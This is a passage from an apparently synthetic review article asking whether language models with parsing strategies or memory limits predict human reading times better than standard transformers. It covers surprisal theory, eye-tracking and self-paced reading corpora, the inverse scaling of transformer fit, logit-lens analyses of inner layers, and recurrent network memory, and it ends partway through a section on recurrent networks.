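# Do language models with parsing strategies and memory limits predict human reading better than standard transformers?

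## How language models are compared with human readers

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, use these probabilities to estimate what readers expect. People slow down at words they did not expect, so a model with human-like expectations should predict where they slow down. Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that can access every earlier word of the text and has no explicit grammar. People, by contrast, forget what they read a few lines back, confuse similar words, and, according to many theories, assemble words into phrases as they read. Some researchers have therefore given language models a human-like parsing strategy (a procedure for working out the phrases of a sentence word by word) or a memory limit, and tested whether these models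 predict human reading better than standard transformers do.

### Surprisal and surprisal theory

Nearly all of these tests start from one number. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when it is calculated with base-2 logarithms, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word that was certain to appear has a surprisal of 0 bits, and a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit. A word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits, so it is as unlikely as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) gives an average of 10.5 bits for English words when the model uses only each word's frequency and not its context. Papers that use natural logarithms report surprisal in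 nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) proposed surprisal as a measure of how hard a word is to process. Hale computed it using a grammar whose rules have probabilities and a parser, a program that works out which grammatical structures a sentence could have. At each word, the parser adds up the probabilities of all the structures that fit the words so far. This total shrinks as new words rule structures out. A word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio between the total before the word and the total after it. If a word cuts the total from 0.02 to 0.005, the ratio is 4 and the surprisal is 2 bits. On this account, the effort of reading comes from ruling out structures.

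Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived surprisal in a different way. Levy assumed that a reader holds a probability distribution over the possible complete structures of the sentence, and that a word's difficulty is how much it changes that distribution. Relative entropy measures this change and is zero when the distribution stays the same. For example, suppose a reader is considering three complete sentences with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next word fits only the last two. Their probabilities must now sum to one, so they double to 0.6 and 0.4. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the factor by which the remaining probabilities grew, here log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The word had a probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is also 1 bit. The two are always equal, because a new word multiplies the probability of every remaining structure by one over the word's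 probability, and the logarithm of that factor is the word's surprisal.

The proof implies that the structures a reader or model builds affect reading difficulty only through the word probabilities they produce. Levy therefore called surprisal a "causal bottleneck." A parser that builds phrase structure and a network that builds none would predict identical reading times if they gave every word the same probability. Within surprisal theory, then, a human-like parsing strategy or memory limit can help a model predict reading only by making its word probabilities more like those of human readers.

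### From bits to milliseconds

Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, measured how reading time changes with surprisal. They estimated word probabilities with a simple model based on counts of three-word sequences, and used a flexible regression to find the shape of the relation. Reading time rose linearly with surprisal for words ranging from near-certain to one-in-a-million. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, put Smith and Levy's slope at 3.75 milliseconds per bit, and found a slope between 2 and 4 milliseconds per bit in each of the eleven languages they studied.

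If two words have the same length and frequency, but one has a probability of 1/8 in its context and the other 1/1024, their surprisals differ by 7 bits. At 3.75 milliseconds per bit, readers should spend about 26 milliseconds longer on the unlikely word, or 14 to 28 milliseconds using the range from Wilcox and colleagues. This research needs many observations because the effect is small compared with reading times, which run to a few hundred milliseconds and vary a lot between readers and from moment to moment.

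Studies have disagreed about whether reading time rises linearly with surprisal. In 2021, Brothers and Kuperberg reported, from a large experiment with carefully constructed sentences, that reading time instead falls in proportion to a word's probability. That pattern would be expected if readers simply prepared likely words in advance, and it implies that the difference between a one-in-a-thousand word and a one-in-ten-thousand word should hardly matter. Shain, Meister and colleagues, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024), then analysed six reading datasets with over 2.2 million data points. Regressions that used surprisal predicted unseen data better than regressions that used raw probability, and a linear effect of surprisal predicted better than curves that bent either way. When they reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data with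 probabilities from GPT-2, those data also favoured surprisal. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry on the 2021 study in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, an eye-movement experiment by Buggy and colleagues in 2026, which found a logarithmic effect. The linear link between surprisal and reading time seems safe enough to use for comparing models, though Shain and colleagues noted that surprisal need not be the only source of difficulty.

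Researchers have measured what people expect with the cloze task, in which volunteers fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. But Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that comparing the probabilities of two unlikely words this way would take many millions of participants, which is one reason to use a language model instead.

### Measuring reading

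In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. The method is cheap, but key presses lag behind mental processing. Smith and Levy found that the slowdown from an unlikely word began on the next word and lasted through the third word after the unlikely one. Psycholinguists call this delayed effect spillover. With eye tracking, the slowdown began on the unlikely word itself and extended only one word further, but the total slowdown was nearly the same.

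Eye trackers yield several measures per word. If a reader's eyes rest on a word for 200 milliseconds, move to another part of it for 100, jump back to an earlier phrase for 250, return to the word for 150 and then move on to the right, the first fixation is 200 milliseconds. Gaze duration, the sum of all fixations before the eyes first leave the word, is 300. Go-past time, which runs from the first landing until the eyes pass the word to the right and includes rereading, is 700. Total fixation time, the sum of all fixations on the word, is 450. Wilcox and colleagues concentrated on gaze duration, reasoning that first fixations mostly reflect word recognition, while later words can influence total time.

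The other common measure comes from electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is smaller for predictable words, a finding that Kuperberg and Jaeger (2016) trace back to Kutas and Hillyard in 1980. Merkx and Frank (2020), in *Human Sentence Processing*, measured the N400 as the average voltage at electrodes over the centre and back of the head between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word. Their EEG participants saw words at a fixed pace, so they could not slow down and only their brain responses could vary.

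Most of the reading times come from a few public datasets. *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the six English ones that recur throughout this literature.

| Corpus | Method | Readers | Material | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | self-paced reading | 181 | 10 stories | 10,256 |
| Brown | self-paced reading | 35 | 13 passages | 7,188 |
| UCL | self-paced reading and eye tracking | 117 and 48 | isolated sentences | 4,957 |
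| Dundee | eye tracking | 10 | 67 newspaper editorials | 51,501 |
| GECO | eye tracking | 14 | one novel | 56,441 |
| Provo | eye tracking | 84 | 55 short passages | 2,746 |

The table shows a trade-off between the number of readers and the amount of text. Dundee has many words but ten readers, while Provo has few words but many readers. All six corpora consist of ordinary text, or at least of sentences not designed to isolate one grammatical property. To isolate a property, experimenters write controlled sets of sentences that differ in a single structural feature.

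### The test of fit

Long words take longer to read than short ones, and rare words longer than common ones, whatever the context. Researchers therefore judge a model by how much its surprisal improves predictions of reading time beyond what such properties already explain. They compare two regressions, which are statistical formulas that predict reading time from a weighted set of word properties. One includes the model's surprisal and the other leaves it out.

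Following the usual method, Bu and colleagues used half of each corpus to fit their regressions and two quarters to evaluate them. The baseline regression predicted reading times from each word's length, frequency and position in the sentence, and from the previous word's length, frequency and reading time, to account for spillover. It also allowed speed and sensitivity to every predictor to vary between readers. The target regression added the language model's surprisal for the current and previous words. Both regressions then predicted reading times that had not been used to fit them. The language model's fit is the difference between the two regressions' log-likelihoods, where log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a regression gives to the observed reading times.

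This example uses invented numbers for three unseen words. Each regression predicts a bell curve centered on its best estimate, with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The gain for a word is the baseline's squared error minus the target's squared error, divided by 5,000 (twice the squared standard deviation).

| Word | Observed time (ms) | Baseline prediction | Prediction with surprisal | Gain in log-likelihood |
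|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 330 | 310 | +0.16 |
| B | 420 | 350 | 380 | +0.66 |
| C | 340 | 335 | 325 | −0.04 |

Surprisal helped with A and B and hurt slightly with C, for a total gain of 0.78. Real gains per word are far smaller. Using reading times averaged over readers, Wilcox and colleagues got gains between 0.012 and 0.040 for gaze duration with their multilingual model. A gain of zero or below on unseen data means that surprisal added no predictive information beyond the baseline.

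Papers report this result in different ways, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Bu and colleagues report the total, which is 0.78 in the invented case and grows with the number of words in the corpus. Wilcox and colleagues report the mean per word, here 0.26. Merkx and Frank report the drop in deviance, which is minus two times the log-likelihood, so their figure would be 1.56. They also calculated it on the data used to fit their models, where an extra predictor cannot worsen the fit, and added a minus sign wherever higher surprisal went with faster reading. A negative number in their charts therefore means something different from a negative number in other papers.

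Even if every paper used the same formula, their results would not be directly comparable, because the underlying data differ. Bu and colleagues discarded words that the eyes skipped, whereas Wilcox and colleagues kept them with a reading time of zero. Most language models also work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so researchers have to add up the surprisals of a word's fragments. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, show that GPT-2 splits "don't" after the n, while a standard linguistic scheme splits it before. They ran the same model on the same eye-tracking data with several such ways of dividing the text and concluded that the resulting gains are not directly comparable, because each division changes both the observations and the control predictors. Models can therefore be meaningfully ranked only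 within one paper, on one dataset and against one baseline.

### Attention in a standard transformer

A transformer builds its representation of each word by mixing in information from earlier words, an operation called attention. For every word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current word *i* is compared with the key of each earlier word *j* by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. The better they match, the more of word *j*'s value flows into the new representation of word *i*. The network first gives word *j* a score *s* and then turns the scores into weights *a*:

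$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

*d* is the length of the lists, and *m* runs over word *i* and every word before it. The second step, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, invented scores of 2, 0 and 1 for three words give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The network does this many times in parallel and in successive layers.

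The formula does not include the distance between the two words, so a word thousands of positions back can receive as much weight as an adjacent word if its key matches. Oh and Linzen describe the result as a store of the text that does not decay over time, in a window that can span tens of thousands or even millions of words. The network receives information about word order with its input and can learn to favour recent words, but it does not have to. Most of the memory limits that researchers have tried on transformers either add a term to this formula or restrict the range of *j*.

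### What human readers do differently

People build an interpretation as the words come in. Levy cites an experiment by Altmann and Kamide in which listeners looked at the plausible objects in a picture as soon as they heard the verb, before any object had been mentioned. Researchers agree much less on how many interpretations a person considers at once. Hale distinguished serial theories, in which the reader keeps one analysis and must repair it when it fails, from theories in which the reader keeps a limited set of analyses and theories in which the reader keeps all of them. The choice matters for explaining garden-path sentences, whose beginnings suggest a reading that a later word rules out. Theories also differ on when a reader commits to a phrase. In left-corner parsing, for instance, the reader proposes a phrase once its first part has appeared.

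Working memory is the other limit. In "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage", four words separate the verb "leaves" from its subject, "violinist". Psychologists have two main accounts of why such long dependencies might be hard to process. One is decay, in which the memory of "violinist" fades with time or distance. The other is interference from similar words. According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, readers fetch the earlier word by its features (here, a noun that can be the subject of "leaves"), and "conductor" has those features too. Oh and Linzen give an extreme case, "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", in which readers struggle to tell who ate. They also cite people's tendency to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", mistaking the nearby singular noun "table" for the subject. Bu and colleagues likewise divide the memory limits they tested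 into those that depend on distance and those that depend on the content of the words in between.

Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, measured the cost of such dependencies on a large scale. They had 475 people read controlled sentences in which the subject and the main verb stayed the same while the material between them changed, and they compared reading times at the verb:

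| Between subject and verb | Words | Time at the verb (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 490 |
| "in the large orchestra" | 4 | 512 |
| "that followed the conductor" | 4 | 539 |
| "that the conductor followed" | 4 | 583 |
| two clauses of the "that followed" type | 9 | 504 |
| two clauses, one inside the other, of the "that the conductor followed" type | 9 | 553 |

The three four-word cases share a distance but differ by up to 71 milliseconds, so distance alone cannot explain the gap. Readers were faster on the nine-word cases than on their four-word counterparts, which contradicted the prediction of memory theories and surprised the researchers. Several kinds of language models, from word-sequence counts to transformers, reproduced part of the pattern but underestimated how much human readers slowed down.

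Memory limits and expectation can have opposite effects on reading time. More words before a verb give the reader more time to forget earlier words, but also more evidence about which verb is coming. Levy's theory predicts that in some constructions the added words make the verb faster to read, and Levy (2013) treats the conflict between the two approaches as unresolved. This leaves open how a model should represent a memory limit. If poor memory distorts what readers expect, a forgetful language model should produce surprisals that predict reading better. If retrieving a word instead takes time beyond the effects of prediction, adjusting the model's probabilities is not guaranteed to capture that time. Nusbaumer and colleagues lean towards this second explanation of their results.

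### What a fair comparison holds equal

A modified model may fit reading times better than a standard transformer for reasons other than the modification, because a language model's accuracy at predicting text also affects its fit. Researchers measure that accuracy by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. Lower perplexity means more accurate prediction, and among small models it usually goes with better fit, although this pattern does not hold for very large models. Bu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92 between perplexity and fit across their models.

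Merkx and Frank took unusual care to match the models when they compared a transformer with a recurrent network, which reads word by word and carries the past in a state of fixed size. They trained both on the same 5.9 million sentences, and their one-layer versions had 9.58 and 9.67 million parameters. Because the random starting values and the order of the training sentences change the result, they trained eight copies of each model, with matching sets of random seeds for the two types. They chose the learning rates so that both types would predict text about equally well, and they used the same regression controls for both.

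The control variables deserve as much attention as the models. Early in training, Merkx and Frank's networks produced surprisals that correlated above 0.9 with word frequency. Without frequency in the baseline, such a network would have appeared to use context when it had only learned which words are common. The choice of frequency estimate also matters, because *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2024) describes a continuing debate over whether frequency and predictability influence reading separately.

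A memory limit often makes a model worse at predicting text, so it may not be possible to match it with a standard model on size, training data and perplexity all at once. Bu and colleagues kept the training equal and let perplexity vary. Merkx and Frank saved their models at ten points during training and compared the curves of fit to human data against accuracy at predicting text, to see which type fit better at the same accuracy. A memory-limited model can predict human reading worse than a standard model with the same training, but better than one with the same perplexity.

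## How well standard transformers predict reading times

For about a decade, language models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predicted text better, usually predicted reading times better too. Then researchers tested larger transformers and found that they predicted text better but reading times worse. As a result, the standard transformers that models with parsing strategies or memory limits have to beat are often not the largest ones.

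### The early trend

In 2018 Goodkind and Bicknell compared LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous few words. Models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better, and the relationship was linear.

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, repeated the comparison with more than two dozen models of four kinds: n-gram models, LSTMs, transformers with GPT-2's design, and recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), which predict a sentence's phrase structure along with its words. They trained each kind on up to four samples of the same text collection, the largest with 2 million sentences, and measured fit on unseen words from Dundee, Brown and Natural Stories. Lower perplexity went with better fit on all three, but at equal perplexity,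 transformers and n-gram models generally fit better than LSTMs and RNNGs, especially on eye-tracking data. On Dundee, n-gram models with twice the perplexity of the neural models sometimes fit better.

The same study scored every model on 34 tests of grammar, such as whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Once the researchers controlled for perplexity, grammar scores had no significant relation to the models' fit to reading times. If fit had kept improving as perplexity fell, the model that best predicted text would also have best predicted reading times, and parsing strategies and memory limits would have added little on ordinary text.

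### The reversal

The first clear exception to this pattern came from Japanese. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) tested 111 models in each of two languages, English and Japanese. The models were transformers of two sizes, LSTMs and n-gram models, and the neural ones varied in how much text they saw and how long they trained. The paper reports rank correlations, which compare two orderings of the same models on a scale from −1 to 1. On the English Dundee data, the correlation between perplexity and fit to reading times was −0.87, so models with lower perplexity generally fit better. On Japanese eye-tracking data, this held only among the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.68 for perplexities above 400. Below 400 the correlation was +0.53, so the better predictors generally fit worse. The best fit to the Japanese data came from an LSTM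 trained on a tenth of the text for 1,000 steps, when other models trained for up to 100,000.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggested that this happens because training pushes a model towards low surprisal on every word, which flattens the differences seen in Japanese reading times. Japanese readers spend less time on verbs and modifiers than on other phrases, and their gaze durations vary more, relative to the average, than those of English readers. However, the Japanese corpus had only 1,643 phrases, and its reading times are for whole phrases, which makes the two languages hard to compare directly.

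The same reversal soon appeared in English. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested seventeen pretrained transformers with 124 million to 66 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, five models of the GPT-Neo family and eight of the OPT family. It compared them on about half of the 770,102 self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and about half of the 195,507 go-past times from Dundee. In all three families and on both corpora, the smallest model gave the best fit, and fit got worse with each step up in size. The relation between perplexity and fit was significant for every combination of family and corpus except GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07).

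Their baseline included word length and position but not word frequency. An earlier study, mainly about a left-corner parser, did include frequency and found the same ordering of the four GPT-2 models, so the omission is not a serious gap.

The two trends can both be right. Oh and Linzen tested transformers of many sizes at many stages of training. On both Natural Stories and Dundee, fit to reading times first rose with predictive accuracy and then fell. The models in the early studies were small and trained on little text, so they were in the range where fit was still rising. When Oh and Schuler tested the 2020 models of Wilcox and colleagues in their own regressions, those models generally fit worse than the ready-made transformers.

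The turning point also depends on what people read. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese transformers of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them on three eye-tracking corpora. The table gives their fit to total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The corpora differ in size, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

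| Corpus | Material | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | news reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | encyclopedia-style texts | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models predicted reading times better for the novel and worse for the encyclopedia texts, while mid-sized models did best for the news. The novel is the only story, but it differs from the other two corpora in many other ways, so Zhu and colleagues could not say whether genre was the cause. Models ranked by size on one corpus will probably rank differently on another.

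### Which words large models get wrong

Oh and Schuler looked for the words on which larger models predict reading times less well. They grouped each regression's errors by properties of the word and the sentence, then searched for the groups where the errors grew fastest with model size. These were names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. On these groups the largest models typically gave surprisals more than 2 bits below those of the smallest, and the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. A large model that has seen "Elvis" gives "Presley" a probability close to one, but people take longer to read a name than an ordinary phrase such as "a singer".

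Large models also led to the opposite error on function words, such as conjunctions and "would" or "might", where the predicted reading times were too long. This happens because the regression converts bits into milliseconds at one rate for all words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers spend 36 extra milliseconds on a name and 12 on "would". A small model gives the name 12 bits and "would" 4 bits, so a rate of 3 milliseconds per bit predicts both exactly. A large model gives the name only 6 bits and "would" still 4. The best single rate is then about 5 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 30 milliseconds for the name (too few) and 20 for "would" (too many).

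A few of the groups involved sentence structure. In Natural Stories, predicted reading times were increasingly too short with larger OPT models at nouns and verbs that complete a long-distance dependency, like "leaves" in the sentence about the violinist. Theories of working memory predict difficulty at these words, but these words contributed less to the reversal than names and nouns did.

### Why larger models fit worse

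Memorisation does not explain why larger models fit reading times worse. The reading corpora use published texts, most of them available online, so a large model might have memorised the passages that participants read. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained transformers of three sizes on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of five reading corpora. The larger models still fit worse on all five. When the researchers then deliberately trained the models on the reading texts, the gap widened, so leaked texts would exaggerate the reversal.

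Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory that are better in models than in human readers. One is long-term memory for the training data. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it. The same goes for rare words and set phrases. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. They also cite a study of experts in subjects like biology and physics, in which some training on specialist text made a model better at predicting how the experts read, but too much made it worse.

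Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied training data and model size separately. Most models of a contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and further training made their predictions worse. They attribute the poor fit of large models mainly to the quantity of training data, but add that a model also needs a certain size to capture human expectations. Two billion tokens is still well over ten times what a 12-year-old has encountered.

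The Chinese results suggest that figure may vary between corpora. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fit total reading times best after roughly 0.2 billion tokens on MECO, 2.5 billion on HKP and 13.5 billion on GECO-CN. By the end of training, it had lost 85 percent of its best fit on MECO, 24 percent on HKP and 3 percent on GECO-CN.

Zhu and colleagues used the same models to test a related proposal from *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) that reading times follow the simple statistics of short word sequences. On this view, a model fits best while its surprisals still resemble those of an n-gram model. On HKP and MECO, fit and resemblance declined together late in training. But the largest model drifted as far from three-word statistics on GECO-CN as on HKP and lost almost no fit on GECO-CN, so the drift cannot fully explain the decline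 in fit.

Oh and Linzen also argue that transformers have superhuman short-term memory, because attention gives them near-perfect access to the current text. In their example, a transformer retrieves the word "onions" from thousands of words back to predict its second occurrence. The clearest evidence comes from repeated passages. Transformers give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predict them less accurately and do not speed up as much as a verbatim memory would allow. Transformers also make fewer agreement errors, such as "keys on the table is rusty", than people do, which suggests that similar nouns interfere less in a transformer than in a reader.

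### What a memory limit could repair

A memory limit affects how a model uses the text it is reading, so it could fix the second problem but mostly not the first. If the model can't access the first "onions", the second "onions" becomes surprising again. If the model confuses similar nouns, it may find the verb of an embedded sentence harder to predict, as people do.

"Tupelo" is different. All the clues lie within the previous eight words, and the fact itself sits in the network's parameters. A limit that fades the text over hundreds of words would leave this prediction untouched. "Presley" after "Elvis" requires only one word of context, so it would survive almost any limit. Oh and Linzen propose other remedies for this kind of knowledge:

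- training on an amount of text closer to what a person meets
- training that gives partial credit for words with similar meanings, so that a model spreads its probability over several plausible cities
- erasing particular facts from a trained model

The first of these might help with short-term memory as well, because transformers learn to copy from earlier text only after considerable training.

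Existing data do not show how much of the misfit comes from what models learned in training and how much from their memory of the preceding text, so it is unclear how much a memory limit could help. Names, the largest group of errors, fit both explanations. A model may predict "Presley" because it learned the name in training or because the name appeared three paragraphs earlier. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account observational and preliminary. They recommend experiments that would separate the two explanations, such as timing people as they read sentences about real people and places and then asking what they already knew.

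### Predictions from the inner layers

All the results so far use the model's final output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that this is the wrong place to look. A transformer computes its prediction in a series of layers, between 6 and 64 in the models they tested. At each word, every layer takes a list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it on. After the last layer, the network turns the list into probabilities in three steps:

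1. It rescales the numbers to a standard range.
2. It multiplies the list by a large table, the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score.
3. It applies softmax, as attention does, to turn the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens is a technique that skips the remaining layers and applies these three steps early. For layer ℓ, with its list of numbers h and the unembedding matrix W, the probabilities are

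$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W\big)$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling of step 1. The result is the prediction the network would make if it stopped at that layer.

A toy example with invented numbers leaves out the rescaling and uses lists of two numbers and a vocabulary of three cities. The columns of the table are (2, 0) for Tupelo, (1, 1) for Memphis and (0, 1) for London. In this example, the list after "born in the city of" is (0, 1) at an inner layer and (2, 1) at the last layer.

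| Layer | List | Scores for Tupelo, Memphis, London | Probability of Tupelo | Surprisal of Tupelo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inner | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 2.7 bits |
| last | (2, 1) | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 bits |

The inner layer does not predict any particular city, much like a reader who does not know the answer, while the last layer predicts the correct one.

Inner layers may encode information in a slightly different format from the last layer, so the researchers also used the tuned lens. It adds a small correction for each layer, trained to bring that layer's predictions close to the last layer's. Neither lens uses human data.

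Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models: four GPT-2 models, seven OPT models (up to 66 billion parameters) and ten Pythia models (up to 12 billion). They used reading times, N400 responses and data from the Maze task, in which a person repeatedly chooses which of two words sensibly continues a sentence. The table shows how well surprisal calculated with the logit lens fits the human data, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000.

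| Data | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | 24.5 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

For self-paced reading and gaze duration, the last layers were usually the worst. For the Maze task they were the best, and N400 responses also tended to favour later layers. (For syntactically difficult sentences, later work finds that deeper layers do better.)

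The researchers then ranked the models again using each model's best layer. Larger models fit as well as smaller ones or better, and the average correlation between size and fit was significantly positive. The main exception was the Maze data for Natural Stories, where larger models still fit worse. Results were more mixed across 13 languages, tested with five multilingual models. The best layer was not the last one in 55 of 66 cases, but it tended to be later than in English, and larger models still fit worse in several languages.

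The improvement came mainly on long, rare words, on which the final layers of large models are too confident. Early layers also use less context. Their surprisals resemble those of a model that sees only the previous word, and the resemblance decreases steadily with depth. Kuribayashi and colleagues connect this to working memory because an early layer behaves somewhat like a reader who uses little of the preceding text. If so, a large standard transformer already contains something like a memory-limited model without being designed that way.

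The result weakens the claim that large transformers are cognitively implausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. As Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out in *The Depth of a Prediction*, the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset using the same data on which they reported the fit. Larger models also usually have more layers to pick from. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the largest OPT model has 64, so the largest model gets about five times as many chances at a good score. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since typically around 80 percent of the inner layers in models with a billion or more parameters beat the best final-layer score in their family. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* also leaves open how to find the right layer without consulting the human data.

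The final layer gives the model's actual prediction, while an inner layer gives a worse one that the model never uses. Human-like expectations in an inner layer can therefore be interpreted in two ways. They may show that large models contain such expectations, or that the models move away from them in later layers, in which case choosing an earlier layer is another way of limiting the model. The data are compatible with both interpretations. They support the conclusion that the final predictions of large transformers are unlike a reader's on ordinary text, but not the broader claim that the networks themselves are unlike a reader.

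In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), logit-lens surprisal predicted reading times best at later layers in two fairly small models, the smallest GPT-2 and a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. Kuribayashi and colleagues had also found that small models do best at later layers and large ones at earlier layers. Both results fit this interpretation, since small models have less excess knowledge for an early exit to remove.

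Riccio and Maturo then tested whether the path to a model's final prediction also helps predict reading times. Two words may both end with a surprisal of 5 bits, but one may reach that value in the first few layers and the other only near the top. They measured how deep in the network each word's surprisal changes most, using ten models and eight English corpora with 81,957 analysed words. People read late-settling words more slowly than equally surprising early-settling ones. The test was stricter than the 2025 one. They chose the best inner layer on one part of the data, included its surprisal among the controls, and measured how much settling depth improved predictions on another part. Pooled over corpora, the gain was significant but tiny, at 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word. When they instead treated the corpora as a sample from all possible corpora, the average gain was 0.07 thousandths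 and not significant (p = 0.37).

### Which transformers the evidence covers

The studies of ordinary English text use a few families of downloadable models: GPT-2 (2019), GPT-Neo and OPT (early 2020s), and Pythia (2023). The largest model they used has 66 billion parameters. Oh and Schuler lacked the computing power to run the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT. Riccio and Maturo (November 2026) used models from the same families with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the new Chinese models have at most 1.4 billion.

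None of these tests includes the much larger models of recent years, such as Llama 3, which was trained on about sixty times as much text as GPT-Neo. If the English trend continues, the final predictions of such models should fit reading times even worse, while their inner layers might fit as well as those of smaller models. Both are extrapolations, and the trend did not hold for the Chinese novel even among small models.

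Whether a model with parsing strategies or memory limits outperforms standard transformers depends heavily on which transformer is the baseline. Oh and Schuler advise researchers to include small pretrained transformers in their baselines instead of taking the largest one available. On the English corpora, GPT-2 small predicts reading times better than GPT-2 XL, which has twelve times as many parameters. A cognitively motivated model that beats only GPT-2 XL may therefore predict reading times no better than a smaller standard transformer.

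## Recurrent networks against transformers

The simplest way to limit a language model's memory is to give it a state of fixed size. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, the state, that has to represent everything it has read. A transformer keeps a separate record of every word. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) write that attention does not compress the earlier text, while a recurrent model is limited by how well it compresses that text. Christiansen and Chater's "now-or-never bottleneck" theory similarly holds that people must recode each word quickly, before the next ones interfere with it. On that theory, recurrent networks should be better models of human readers than transformers.

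### How a fixed state forgets

The oldest design, the simple recurrent network, computes an entirely new state at every word from the old state and the new word. Little survives many rounds of this. The LSTM, introduced in 1997, added gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word. Its central step is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

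Here *c* is the memory, *c̃* is the new content that the network computes from the current word and its previous output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate *f* sets how much of each old entry stays, and the input gate *i* sets how much new content comes in. A third gate controls how much of the memory the network uses for its next prediction. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with two gates and no separate memory. One of its gates replaces both *f* and *i*, so an entry that takes in more new content keeps less of the old.

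Suppose one entry is set to 1 to record that the subject is singular, and its forget gate is 0.9 at every word. The entry falls to 0.66 after four words, 0.39 after nine and 0.01 after forty. The network can learn to hold the gate at 1 until the verb arrives, but the entry is then not free to store anything else. If the network adds new content anyway, the entry holds the sum of old and new, which later steps cannot reliably separate. A long text therefore forces the network to lose some information. Training favours keeping whatever helps predict the next word, which may not be what a person would keep.

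Aurnhammer and Frank (2019), in *Comparing Gated and Simple Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, tested whether gated recurrent networks model human reading better than simple ones. They trained six copies each of a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM on the same 6.47 million sentences, and saved every copy at nine points in training. The reading data came from people who read single sentences from novels, 54 in self-paced reading, 35 with eye tracking and 24 with EEG.

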